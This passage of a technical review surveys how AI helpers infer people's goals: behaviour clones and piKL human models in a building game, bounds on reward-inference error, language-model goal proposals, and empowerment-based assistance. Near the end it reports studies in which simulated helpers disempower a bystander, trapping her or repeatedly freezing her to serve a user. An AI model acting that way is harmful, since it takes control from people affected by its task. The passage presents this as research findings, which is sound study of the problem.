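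### How well each model predicts people

Laidlaw and colleagues measured prediction by *cross entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the action a person actually took:

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

A lower score is better. If the logarithms are natural, a model that always gave the person's action a probability of 15 per cent would score 1.9. The researchers tested the clones and piKL models on recordings left out of their training. They also had each model build 1,000 houses alone and compared its speed with people's.

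| Human model | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, person with assistant | House completed after 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
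| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 80% | 95% |

A score of 12.23 means that the PPO model typically gave the person's next action a probability of about 1 in 200,000. Guessing evenly among 20,000 actions would score 9.9, so the model did worse than chance. It had probably come to put nearly all its probability on its own efficient moves. The combined clone typically gave the person's next action a probability of about 1 in 7.

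The clone predicts single actions well but builds much too slowly, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to *compounding errors*. A clone learns only from situations that people got into. When it makes an unusual mistake, it reaches a situation missing from the recordings, so its next prediction is less reliable and it drifts further from what people did. If each step carried a 2 per cent chance of an unrecoverable slip, the clone would still be on course after 50 steps only 36 per cent of the time. Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes kept walking into each other, so the researchers had to add a rule that made a stuck clone move at random.

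A clone trained on only 18 recordings can also memorize irrelevant details. To reduce this, during training Laidlaw and colleagues randomly swapped the block types, so that a wooden house might become a stone one, and switched off random parts of the network. The combined clone's cross entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.41 without the swapping, and to 2.56 without the switching off.

### The setting between a clone and a planner

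Clones of strong chess players have a similar problem. According to Jacob and colleagues, a network trained to imitate players rated 1900 to 1999 plays below their level in all but the fastest games, where people have little time to plan. Strong players look ahead. A clone that only reacts to the current position can't fully reproduce this, but adding search gives it the missing lookahead.

The search uses the same rule as AssistanceZero to decide which action to simulate next. A constant $c$ in that rule determines how much weight the guiding policy gets compared with the estimated rewards. Earlier work by Grill and colleagues showed that such a search approximately solves

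$$\max_\pi \; \sum_a Q(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $\tau$ is the clone's policy and $\lambda$ grows with $c$. The first part rewards efficient play. The second penalizes distance from what the clone would do.

Suppose a builder can take a direct route, worth 1, or a detour, worth 0, and the clone takes the direct route 20 per cent of the time. Solving the formula gives the following:

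- At $\lambda = 10$, the piKL player takes the direct route 22 per cent of the time, almost like the clone.
- At $\lambda = 1$, it does so 45 per cent of the time.
- At $\lambda = 0.1$, it does so 92 per cent of the time, almost like a perfect planner.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values of $c$ with the combined clone:

| $c$ | Cross entropy, person alone | House completed after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
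|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 60% | 82% | 92% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 36% | 65% | 88% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

They chose 30 because it came closest to people's speed over the whole game without losing much accuracy.

In chess and Go, search made the clones both stronger and better at predicting moves. With 50 simulations per move, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for the strongest chess clone and from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent for the Go clone. In the building game, search made the simulated player much faster but slightly less accurate at every setting. The results may differ because Jacob and colleagues gave the search a learned estimate of future rewards, which Laidlaw and colleagues left out.

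*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) had already used search to help model human partners. It varied the strength of the penalty to simulate players of different skill levels, then trained an agent as a best response to them. Laidlaw and colleagues use much the same method with a single penalty strength, and add a hidden goal.

### Which helpers transferred

A human model can predict people well and still be a poor partner for training a helper. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used AssistanceZero to train one helper with each of the eight simulated humans, then tested every helper with all eight, for 100 games per pair. In most pairs, the simulated human took fewer actions than it did alone and completed at least as much of the house.

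The helpers trained with piKL models did best on both measures, and those trained with PPO and AlphaZero did worst. A simulated player that finishes 96 per cent of a house in five minutes leaves a helper little to do. Almost every action it takes also reliably indicates the plan, so the helper gets little practice with hesitation and mistakes.

The most accurate model of people, the combined clone, did not produce the best helpers. Milli and Dragan similarly found that, in teaching, a model that predicted people's actions better did not improve inference. In the building game, this is probably because the simulated human also determines which situations the helper practises in. A clone that completes only 41 per cent of a house in ten minutes gives the helper less experience with roofs and decorations than a piKL player does.

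This test somewhat favours the piKL models. Three of the eight test partners were piKL models and three were the clones inside them, all derived from the same five people. In their study with real players, Laidlaw and colleagues used only the helper trained with the combined piKL model. Nobody has compared that helper with a clone-trained one in play with real people, so the evidence for piKL over plain cloning comes from simulated humans.

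### How model errors reach the inferred reward

Theoretical results are mixed on how accurate a human model has to be. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that for any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any game with continuous actions, there can be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. They construct this person by changing the behaviour at precisely the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely to happen in practice.

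Their positive result limits the average error. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the one that best fits the recordings, $\pi^*$ the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

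Here $k$ measures how strongly both policies satisfy a smoothness condition. Roughly, the condition rules out a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla when chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation task that violates it.

The divergence on the right side of the bound equals a model's cross entropy minus a term for how unpredictable the person's own choices are, which is the same for every model. The gap of more than 10 in cross entropy between PPO and the combined clone in the building game is therefore also a gap in divergence, except that the two measures weight the states differently. The gap between the clone and its piKL version is only 0.09. If the bound carried over to the building game, choosing piKL for its more realistic speed would add little to the error it allows.

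Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship on simulated people who underestimated chance, cared too little about the future or were still learning the game. In every case, smaller model errors went with smaller reward errors. For a test with human data, they cloned ten people's play in Lunar Lander and treated this clone as the true human. They then mixed increasing amounts of the clone into a near-optimal policy, and the inferred landing site became more accurate as the clone's share grew. This is an easy case, because the model improved by mixing in the true policy, which a real designer doesn't have.

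Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the standard models of behaviour tolerate some kinds of error. They also prove that getting the discount factor or the effects of actions slightly wrong can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Suppose a person can collect 1 point now or walk 50 steps to a larger reward, and she takes the point. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 concludes that the distant reward is worth less than $1/0.95^{50} \approx 13$ points to her. If her discount factor is really 0.9, the reward could be worth up to 194 points.

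Hong and colleagues' bound for short-sighted people is too loose to rule out errors of this size. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and the same two discount factors, it guarantees only that the divergence is at most 100, whereas even the PPO model's divergence from real builders was at most about 12. Skalse and Abate also object that two reward functions with similar parameters can favour very different behaviour. They add that usually no single reward function fits the recordings best, although Hong and colleagues assume that one does.

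The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct type of bias with inference that assumed the Boltzmann rule for everyone. The wrong assumption harmed inference much more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead moves towards a small reward because she hasn't noticed a larger one further away. An observer that assumes the Boltzmann rule infers that she values the two about equally. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studied mistakes about which options a person had. At worst, the observer mistakes her choice for the worst available option and infers the opposite of what she wants.

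The building game avoids several of these problems. Every correct block is worth one point, so the helper doesn't have to infer how much the player values a distant reward. The helper also knows the rules of the world and considers only house plans as possible goals. The success of its cloned and piKL models is therefore consistent with Skalse and Abate's results, which concern much less restricted reward functions.

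One kind of error remains because a piKL player plans its moves as if the helper will do nothing. A real player may leave a gap in a wall because she expects the helper to fill it, and a helper trained with piKL players could mistake the gap for a window. The clone inside piKL was trained on nine assisted games, so it may reproduce some of this behaviour, but cross entropy was higher for people with an assistant (2.20) than for people alone (1.98).

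### Retraining on the user's own play

Carroll and colleagues suggested repeatedly recording people as they play with the current agent and using the new data to correct the human model. Gensyn, a company that runs a network for training AI models on many people's computers, tried a related idea with BlockAssist, a Minecraft helper based on the AssistanceZero set-up. According to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, the helper starts with only basic knowledge of the game's commands, and a recording of each completed game is used to train an updated version. The training runs on the user's own machine, according to Gensyn's documentation, and the user then uploads the new model to a public site.

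In principle, such a helper could learn the habits of the person it works with instead of those of five strangers, but it would have far less data about her than a company could gather from many players. Gensyn's announcement describes BlockAssist as an early demo and includes no measurements of how much the helper improved or whether it saved users work. Gensyn now lists it among the products it no longer actively maintains.

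## Inferring open-ended goals with language models

A more accurate model of the human is useful only if the helper considers the right goal. AssistanceZero does not need to list possible house plans, because a plan splits into separate blocks. A goal such as getting the kitchen ready for guests does not split up this way, and no designer can list every such goal in advance. The helper therefore needs a way to generate candidate goals.

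Even a narrow household task can have too many possible goals to list. Suppose a person wants to gather objects of eleven kinds, up to three of each, in one of five places. This allows $4^{11} \times 5$, or about 21 million, goals. Most of them make no sense, such as putting three remote controls and a salmon on the stove. A language model has learned from text which things usually go together, so it can suggest sensible goals without checking all the others.

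### Proposing goals in a simulated home

Earlier systems used specially trained networks to infer goals. In Watch-And-Help, a 2021 challenge set in simulated three-dimensional apartments, an agent infers a goal from a recorded demonstration, then helps someone achieve the same goal in a new environment, according to the review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026). Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) removed the demonstration in *NOPA*, so the helper has to infer the goal while the person is working. They note that helpers acting on uncertain guesses had often got in the way, for example by undoing what the person had finished.

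NOPA's network compares the current state of the home with its starting state and proposes several goals. For each goal, a planner predicts what the person will do next. If the person does something outside the predicted plan, NOPA discards that goal. When no goals remain, or the predictions run out, the network proposes new goals.

The helper doesn't have to settle on one of these goals. It looks for a subgoal $e$, such as a plate on the table, with the highest value

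$$V(e) = w_r\, p(e) \max(L_M(e) - L_H(e),\, 0) - w_c L_H(e) - w_m \Delta(e)$$

Here $p(e)$ is the share of guesses that include the subgoal, while $L_M$ and $L_H$ are the numbers of steps the person and the helper would need to reach it. $\Delta(e)$ measures how much further the home would be from its original state, which gives the helper a reason to put back objects that nobody needs any more. The three weights $w$ are constants.

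Suppose every guess about the person's goal includes two plates, but the plates go on the dining table in half the guesses and on the coffee table in the other half. Taking the plates to the dining table saves the person 12 steps if that is the right place, so it saves 6 on average. Handing them to her saves 8 steps either way. If the other terms are similar, the helper hands them over.

NOPA significantly outperformed every method Puig and colleagues compared it with. But its network learned from simulated episodes of five types of household task and could only combine 136 predefined relations, such as a plate being on a particular table. Other kinds of goals would have required new training data.

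### How MindZero learns without goal labels

In MindZero, Zhang and colleagues replace such a network with a small language model. At each step, the model takes the person's actions so far as input and generates several hypotheses $m^{(i)}$ about her goal, each with a probability $q^{(i)}$. In the household tasks, it generates ten hypotheses, each consisting of a type of task, a list of objects and a place to put them.

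During training, nobody tells the model which goal was correct. A planner or a larger language model instead estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each hypothesis. The training reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q^{(i)} \log\Big[P(a_{1:t} \mid m^{(i)}, s_{1:t})\, P(m^{(i)})\Big] - \sum_{i=1}^{N} q^{(i)} \log q^{(i)}$$

The first sum is higher for goals that explain the observed actions $a_{1:t}$ in the states $s_{1:t}$ and were plausible to begin with. The rest of the formula is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is higher when the model spreads them more evenly.

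Suppose a person has taken two plates from a cabinet, and the model suggests that she is either setting the table or loading the dishwasher. The two goals have equal priors of 0.5. Her actions have a probability of 0.06 if she is setting the table and 0.02 if she is loading the dishwasher, so the products in the square brackets are 0.03 and 0.01. The reward then depends on the model's confidence:

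| Probability given to setting the table | Explanation | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.06 | 0.69 | −3.36 |
| 75% | −3.78 | 0.56 | −3.22 |
| 100% | −3.51 | 0.00 | −3.51 |

The reward is highest at 75 per cent, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule. Without the entropy term, the reward would be highest at 100 per cent.

The reward is also higher for better hypotheses. If the model replaced the dishwasher goal with one whose product was 0.02, the highest possible reward would rise from −3.22 to −3.00. But the hypotheses have to differ. If the model wrote "set the table" twice and gave each copy 50 per cent, the reward would be −2.81, even though the model had left out the dishwasher.

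Without the prior $P(m)$, MindZero could also propose a goal that includes every object in the home, which would explain almost any action because picking up anything counts as progress. In the household tasks, Zhang and colleagues set this prior by having a large language model rate how plausible each goal is. The same language model estimates the probabilities of the person's actions, so MindZero learns its assumptions about how people behave. AssistanceZero's goal head, by contrast, learns from the true plan.

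### Speed and accuracy in the tests

Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero in two simulated environments. In the first, a grid game, a person wants to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, so there are only 28 possible goals. The second uses household tasks from Puig and colleagues, and the helper chooses subgoals with NOPA's method. The main measure is *speedup*, the time a person needs alone divided by the time needed with the helper, minus one. At a speedup of 19 per cent, a task that takes 100 steps alone takes 84 with the helper.

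The small models in the table have 4 billion parameters. The last column gives the estimated computation in trillions of operations.

| Source of the inferred goals | Speedup, grid | Speedup, household | Computation, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.0% | −2.2% | – |
| Small Qwen3 model | 1.4% | 2.3% | 213 |
| Small Qwen3 model with MindZero training | 23.0% | 19.1% | 201 |
| Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters | 1.0% | 12.3% | 1,102 |
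| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% | not public |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% | not public |

In the household tasks, the trained model did about as well as Gemini 3 Flash. It did better than the largest Qwen3 model while using less than a fifth of the computation. In the grid, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash kept changing their guesses, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up in time.

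The grid comparison favours MindZero because only MindZero's instructions included the hint that the person always picks up the nearer object first. The household test had only 16 episodes, and one of its two apartments is also listed as a training apartment. Zhang and colleagues did not test NOPA's own goal network, so the results don't show how much a language model improves on it.

The household speedup fell from 19.1 to 17.0 per cent without the judgement of plausibility, to 10.3 per cent when the model wrote only one hypothesis, and to 5.2 per cent without the entropy term. Using several hypotheses therefore helped, but when their probabilities were badly spread, they were less useful than a single guess.

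MindZero training also made small models much better at answering questions about people's goals and beliefs. On two-choice questions about the grid, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 37.7 to 95.0 per cent, compared with 83.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. On household questions, the small model's accuracy rose from 42.8 to 72.7 per cent. AutoToM, a method that uses a language model to do explicit Bayesian inference for each question, reached 54.7 per cent with the same small model and needed about 14 times as much computation. But with Gemini 3 Flash, AutoToM reached 80.2 per cent, more than any MindZero model.

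Models that answered questions well did not always assist well. The best MindZero model on household questions, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, scored 77.8 per cent, but the same base model trained for assistance achieved a speedup of only 4.3 per cent. The base model could not write its hypotheses in the required format, so the researchers first trained it to imitate another model's output. They suspect that it also learned that model's poor guesses.

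Twelve students then took the person's place in four household tasks. The average speedup was 2.6 per cent with the untrained small model, 19.7 per cent with MindZero and 23.4 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. The untrained model slowed people down in two of the tasks, while MindZero helped in all four. The difference between MindZero and Gemini was not statistically significant, but the study could easily have missed a real difference, because the published standard errors, about 6 percentage points for each, match the variation among four tasks.

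### Keeping several goals open on a robot arm

A helper can also consider several possible goals at once without special training. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such a helper for people who steer a robot arm with a joystick. A language model receives a description of the scene and the goals the person has already completed or rejected, then proposes next steps, such as opening the oven or picking up a sponge.

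The program asks for many proposals in parallel and groups those that mean the same thing. If $n$ is the number of proposals so far and $f_1$ is the number of goals proposed only once, it stops when

$$1 - \frac{f_1}{n} \ge 0.95$$

With 20 proposals, it can stop if only one goal has appeared exactly once. The list is therefore longer when the scene suggests many different tasks and shorter when the next step is obvious. The formula only estimates how likely the language model's next proposal is to be on the list already, so the person's actual goal may still be missing.

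Each goal comes with a short program for moving the arm. The helper compares each program's movement with the joystick input and updates the goals' weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight by $\exp[\beta(\text{sim}+1)]$, where sim is 1 if the directions match and −1 if they are opposite. This method is a *particle filter*, which tracks a changing hidden quantity with a limited set of guesses.

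No goal's weight can exceed 0.95, so the helper can revise its estimate quickly. Suppose there are two goals, $\beta = 1$, and the person suddenly steers away from goal A and straight towards goal B. Each update then shifts the odds towards B by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The arm helps with a goal only while that goal's weight is above 0.8. Starting from 0.95, the weight of A drops below this level after one update. If it could reach 0.9999, the drop would take four updates.

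When the arm helps, its movement makes up only 10 per cent of the combined command, so the person can always override it. If her input points away from every proposed movement, the arm stops helping. The language model can use this feedback when it proposes the next list.

Twelve people tried the method on tabletop tasks. In two scenes where the researchers had prepared suitable movements, it succeeded more often and took less time than two other recent systems. One, CASPER, picks a single goal and then automates the task. It often picked the wrong goal, and people had to override it until it picked the right one. The other, SAPS, let people say their goal aloud, but eight of the twelve ranked it last. Some complained that it resisted their inputs, so knowing the goal was not enough to make it a good helper.

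In a third scene, the particle-filter method started with no prepared movements and learned from the person's steering. On the third attempt, its success rate was 100 per cent, compared with about 67 per cent for SAPS. However, people also got practice with the task over the repeated attempts.

Eleven of the twelve people preferred the particle-filter method overall. Its main benefit over an ordinary joystick was less effort, since people spent less time steering but were about as fast and successful.

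### What an instruction leaves open

Google DeepMind's SIMA agents follow instructions in ordinary language in commercial three-dimensional video games. But an instruction usually describes only part of a goal, so a helper may still have to infer the rest.

In *Talking-to-Build*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4 Turbo to Minecraft so that players could ask it to build things. When a player asked for a huge, fancy house with a bed, a sofa, a bookshelf and a fireplace, the system chose the size, materials and layout itself. In Laidlaw and colleagues' building game, such a request would still leave almost every block undecided. The system checked its work for problems such as invalid block codes or missing doors, but it had no way to check whether the house matched what the player had in mind.

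Thirty people used this system and an interface with fixed commands. They rated the game experience at 3.36 out of 4 with the language model and 3.00 with the commands, a significant difference. For complex tasks, the language model's usability rating fell from 3.12 to 2.58, close to the 2.47 for fixed commands. Players experienced delays and often had to repeat requests. Some wanted the system to ask for clarification or to better understand phrases like "in front of my house".

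A person's movements can reveal some of what her instructions leave out, so CLIPS (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) infers her goal from both. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) adapted grids from that work to test language models. In one example, a person walks to a red door and asks for the red key. That door and a yellow one both block her way to the gem she seems to want, so a good helper brings the yellow key too.

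The test had 20 such scenarios, and 52 people did ten each. People identified the intended goal 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 85 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 80 per cent, but only when given seven solved examples and some extra rules. With nearly the same information as people had, including two worked scenarios, GPT-4o scored 50 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 60 per cent. Each model attempted each scenario once in each condition, so a single answer changes its score by 5 points. GPT-4o's lead over people therefore doesn't show that it was better at this task.

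Paying attention to a partner doesn't always make an agent more effective. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (Shaji, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that had to work with a partner to match coloured boxes. Qwen3-Coder asked for clarification and planned around its partner more often than the other two models, but finished only 50 per cent of its sessions. MiniMax-M2 showed little of this behaviour and often duplicated its partner's work, yet it finished 96 per cent. Because both players could see the target colours, the experiment doesn't show whether the models could infer a hidden goal.

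### When the guesses come with numbers

The clearest advantage of language models is that they can propose sensible goals without a purpose-built set of examples. In practice, designers still limit which goals the model can propose. MindZero's household prompt, for example, lists five types of task, eleven kinds of object and five places, and the model can only suggest goals built from these options.

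The probabilities for these goals are harder to trust. Zhang and colleagues report how accurate MindZero's guesses are, but not whether goals given a probability of 80 per cent turn out to be right 80 per cent of the time. A helper needs that information to weigh the benefit of acting against the risk of a mistake. Fu and colleagues set each goal's initial weight by how often the language model proposes it. If nine out of ten proposals are to open the oven, that goal's weight starts at 0.9, which is already above the threshold for helping. The helper could therefore act before the person has touched the joystick, based only on what the language model tends to propose.

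Waiting for more evidence reduces this risk but leaves less of the task to help with. Slow inference has the same drawback. Zhang and colleagues left AutoToM out of the assistance tests because it was too slow for real-time use. MindZero is much faster, but it has to process a longer history as the task goes on.

MindZero also doesn't model how the person reasons about the helper, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Like a helper trained with piKL players, it could therefore misread a task that she leaves for the helper.

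## Helping without inferring the reward

A helper that proposes goals, with or without a language model, can still act on the wrong one. A helper can instead increase what the human can do, whatever the goal is. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can clear a path without knowing which room the person wants to reach. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) developed this idea in *AvE* as an alternative to goal inference. They measure a person's control over her surroundings by her *empowerment*, a quantity Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005.

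### Counting what a person can do

Suppose a person in state $s$ takes a sequence of $T$ actions, $\vec{A}_T$, and ends up in state $S_T$. Her empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A}_T \mid s)} \Big[ H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid \vec{A}_T, s) \Big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, and the difference in the brackets is the *mutual information* between her actions and the final state. It measures, in bits, how much her actions determine where she ends up. The maximum covers every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment doesn't depend on what she wants or usually does. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach.

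A person in the corner of a 5 × 5 grid can stay put or move up, down, left or right. Boxes fill both neighbouring squares, so after three moves she is still in the corner and her empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. If a helper removes one box, she can reach seven squares within three moves, and her empowerment rises to $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits. Removing the other box adds only three squares and raises her empowerment to 3.3 bits.

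The squares add to her empowerment only if she can choose among them. If an icy floor sent her to one of the seven at random, whatever she did, the two entropies would be equal and her empowerment would be zero. A second door to the same room would not increase her empowerment either.

### A cheap substitute and its tests

Du and colleagues add the human's empowerment, multiplied by a constant, to any general reward the helper has, such as one for avoiding collisions. Calculating empowerment exactly takes too long when positions are continuous and a person is waiting, so they simulate a few random action sequences from the current state and use the variance of the final states instead.

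Variance is only a rough guide to how much choice a person has. If a person on a line can end up at 0 or 10, the variance of their final position is 25 and their empowerment is one bit. If they can end up at any whole number from 0 to 10, the variance falls to 10 but their empowerment rises to about 3.5 bits. Random disturbances also increase the variance without giving anyone more control, so the method assumes that noise is small and similar everywhere.

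In a grid test, a simulated human started in a corner or in the centre, surrounded by boxes that the helper could move. She walked straight towards a goal that the helper could not see. The table covers 100 trials for each starting position, and its averages leave out trials in which she had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

| Helper | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
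|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two, true goal included | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers goal from two, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers goal from all squares | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Maximizes the variance substitute | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the helper put a box on the true goal. The human then waited next to the box, and because she didn't move, the helper learned nothing more. An empowerment helper would have moved the box away. But waiting beside a box is good evidence of where someone wants to go, and Woodward and colleagues' helper learned to draw conclusions from a human who stood still. The failures that occurred when every square was on the list of possible goals therefore show a weakness of this inference method,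 while a missing goal is a problem for any method that relies on a fixed list.

Du and colleagues also added the variance reward to a Lunar Lander copilot modelled on the one by Reddy and colleagues. An erratic simulated pilot landed successfully in 11.6 per cent of games when flying alone, 8.5 per cent with an ordinary copilot and 30.7 per cent with the copilot that used the variance reward. The two copilots did about equally well with a slow pilot.

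Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, in varying order, while the copilots continued to learn. The average success rate was 17 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the one that had the extra reward, a significant difference. The new copilot slowed and steadied the craft, and people said it made parts of the task easier. They also reported more control, but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. When the researchers made the extra reward too large, the copilot kept the craft hovering instead of landing it.

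Both copilots still earned a reward for landing at the right site, which they could not see. The study therefore tested empowerment as an addition to implicit goal inference, and it doesn't show that a copilot could do without a goal.

### Learning to estimate empowerment

Random simulations become less useful as the world gets more complicated, because few of them resemble anything a person would do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead learn from the human's actual behaviour. They maximize *effective empowerment*:

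$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $I$ is again mutual information, and $s^+$ is the state a random number of steps later, about ten on average at $\gamma = 0.9$. If a person chooses evenly between two doors that lead to different rooms, her choice carries one bit of information about where she will be next. If she always takes the left door, her choice carries none, although her ordinary empowerment is still one bit.

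To estimate this, the method trains three neural networks, each of which outputs a list of numbers. The output $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ represents the current state and both players' actions, $\phi'(s, a^R)$ leaves out the human's action, and $\psi(s^+)$ represents a later state. Training takes many moments from recorded play and adjusts the networks until each moment matches its own future better than the futures of the others. This is called *contrastive learning*. Apart from a constant, the helper's reward is then

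$$(\phi - \phi')^\top \psi(s^+) \approx \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}$$

Suppose a person who steps left has an 80 per cent chance of being in the pantry soon after, compared with 40 per cent if we ignore her step. When she gets there, the helper gets a reward of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If her step makes no difference to where she ends up, the reward is $\log 1 = 0$. The helper uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize these rewards over time. A version that maximized only the immediate reward did much worse.

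### What the theorem guarantees

More control is useful only if it helps people get what they want. Myers and colleagues prove a connection for a human who follows the Boltzmann rule. Let $J$ be the reward she can expect, averaged over all the reward functions she might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a long enough horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

At $\beta = 1$, an effective empowerment of 0.01 therefore guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27, and 0.04 guarantees at least 0.54. A helper could raise this lower limit without increasing the average reward.

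The proof relies on the human's reward function, even though the helper never infers it. Over a very long horizon, the human's action carries information about the future only through what it reveals about her reward function. It can reveal much only if she strongly prefers some actions to others, which under the Boltzmann rule requires that her choice greatly affect her reward. A helper with high effective empowerment has therefore created a situation in which the human's actions reveal a lot about her goal, but the helper does not use that information.

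The theorem also needs two strong assumptions. One is that, given enough time, the human can reach every state, which is untrue if an action can't be undone, such as breaking a vase. The other is a uniform prior, under which every way of distributing reward over the states is equally likely. Myers and colleagues note that other priors would require a correction in favour of states that people are more likely to want. To make that correction, a designer would need to know something about people's goals.

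### Results by environment

Myers and colleagues first tested their method on Du and colleagues' grid with 2, 5, 7 or 10 boxes. With two boxes, their method learned more slowly than the variance substitute but reached a similar reward. With more boxes, their method earned much more, while the variance substitute did worse than a helper that acted at random. Two methods that inferred a goal or a reward function also failed on all but the easiest version.

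In the cooking game Overcooked, the helper worked with a behaviour clone and saw the kitchen as an image. These are the average scores:

| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Reward inference | Variance substitute | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The contrastive method performed best in every kitchen. But the reward-inference helper did no better than a random one in two kitchens and did much worse in the third, so beating it is weak evidence against goal inference in general. The comparison involved no people, and it did not include a helper that knew the players wanted soup or one trained with labelled goals, like AssistanceZero.

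### When the goal is plain

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the contrastive helper learned to wait until the human put an onion in an empty pot and then add another. Myers and colleagues present this as following the human's lead. A helper that knew the aim was to deliver soup would have had good reason to first fill the nearly full pot at the top of the kitchen.

Du and colleagues' grid experiment shows the same loss. With the human in the centre and two candidate goals, she reached her goal in 2.57 steps on average when the helper inferred it, compared with 4.80 with the empowerment helper. Keeping other routes open has little value when her goal is known.

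People also choose goals that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. A helper that maximized the family's future options would have a reason to discourage the decision.

### When goals have a structure

Helping someone build a house is difficult for an empowerment helper. In Laidlaw and colleagues' building game, the player has unlimited blocks and can place or break any block within reach, so finishing a wall for her barely changes what she can do in her next few moves. If the helper counted only the places she could move to, it would even have a reason to knock the wall down, because the wall blocks her way.

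A longer horizon doesn't solve the problem if the helper assigns every arrangement of blocks the same probability. Like the untrained PPO helper, it would be guessing among ten block types, so it would do better to wait. Early help is worthwhile only because houses share a structure, which AssistanceZero learns from examples and a uniform prior leaves out.

### When other people share the world

A helper can also give one person more control by taking it from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and a helper in 5 × 5 grids with movable boxes. They say that the helper *disempowers* the bystander if her effective empowerment, added up over a game, is lower than it would be with a helper that acts at random. They trained helpers on 100 random layouts for each set of abilities. One kind of helper maximized the user's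 empowerment, and the other earned reward for acting towards the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost control:

| What the helper can do | Empowerment helper | Goal-directed helper |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

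In one layout, an empowerment helper pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and could not pull them back. It then stayed on the goal for the rest of the game. In another, a helper left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. When the helper could freeze people, the goal-directed helper repeatedly froze the bystander when she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated her movements as a disturbance. The empowerment helper had less reason to do this, because its calculation already assumed she would move at random.

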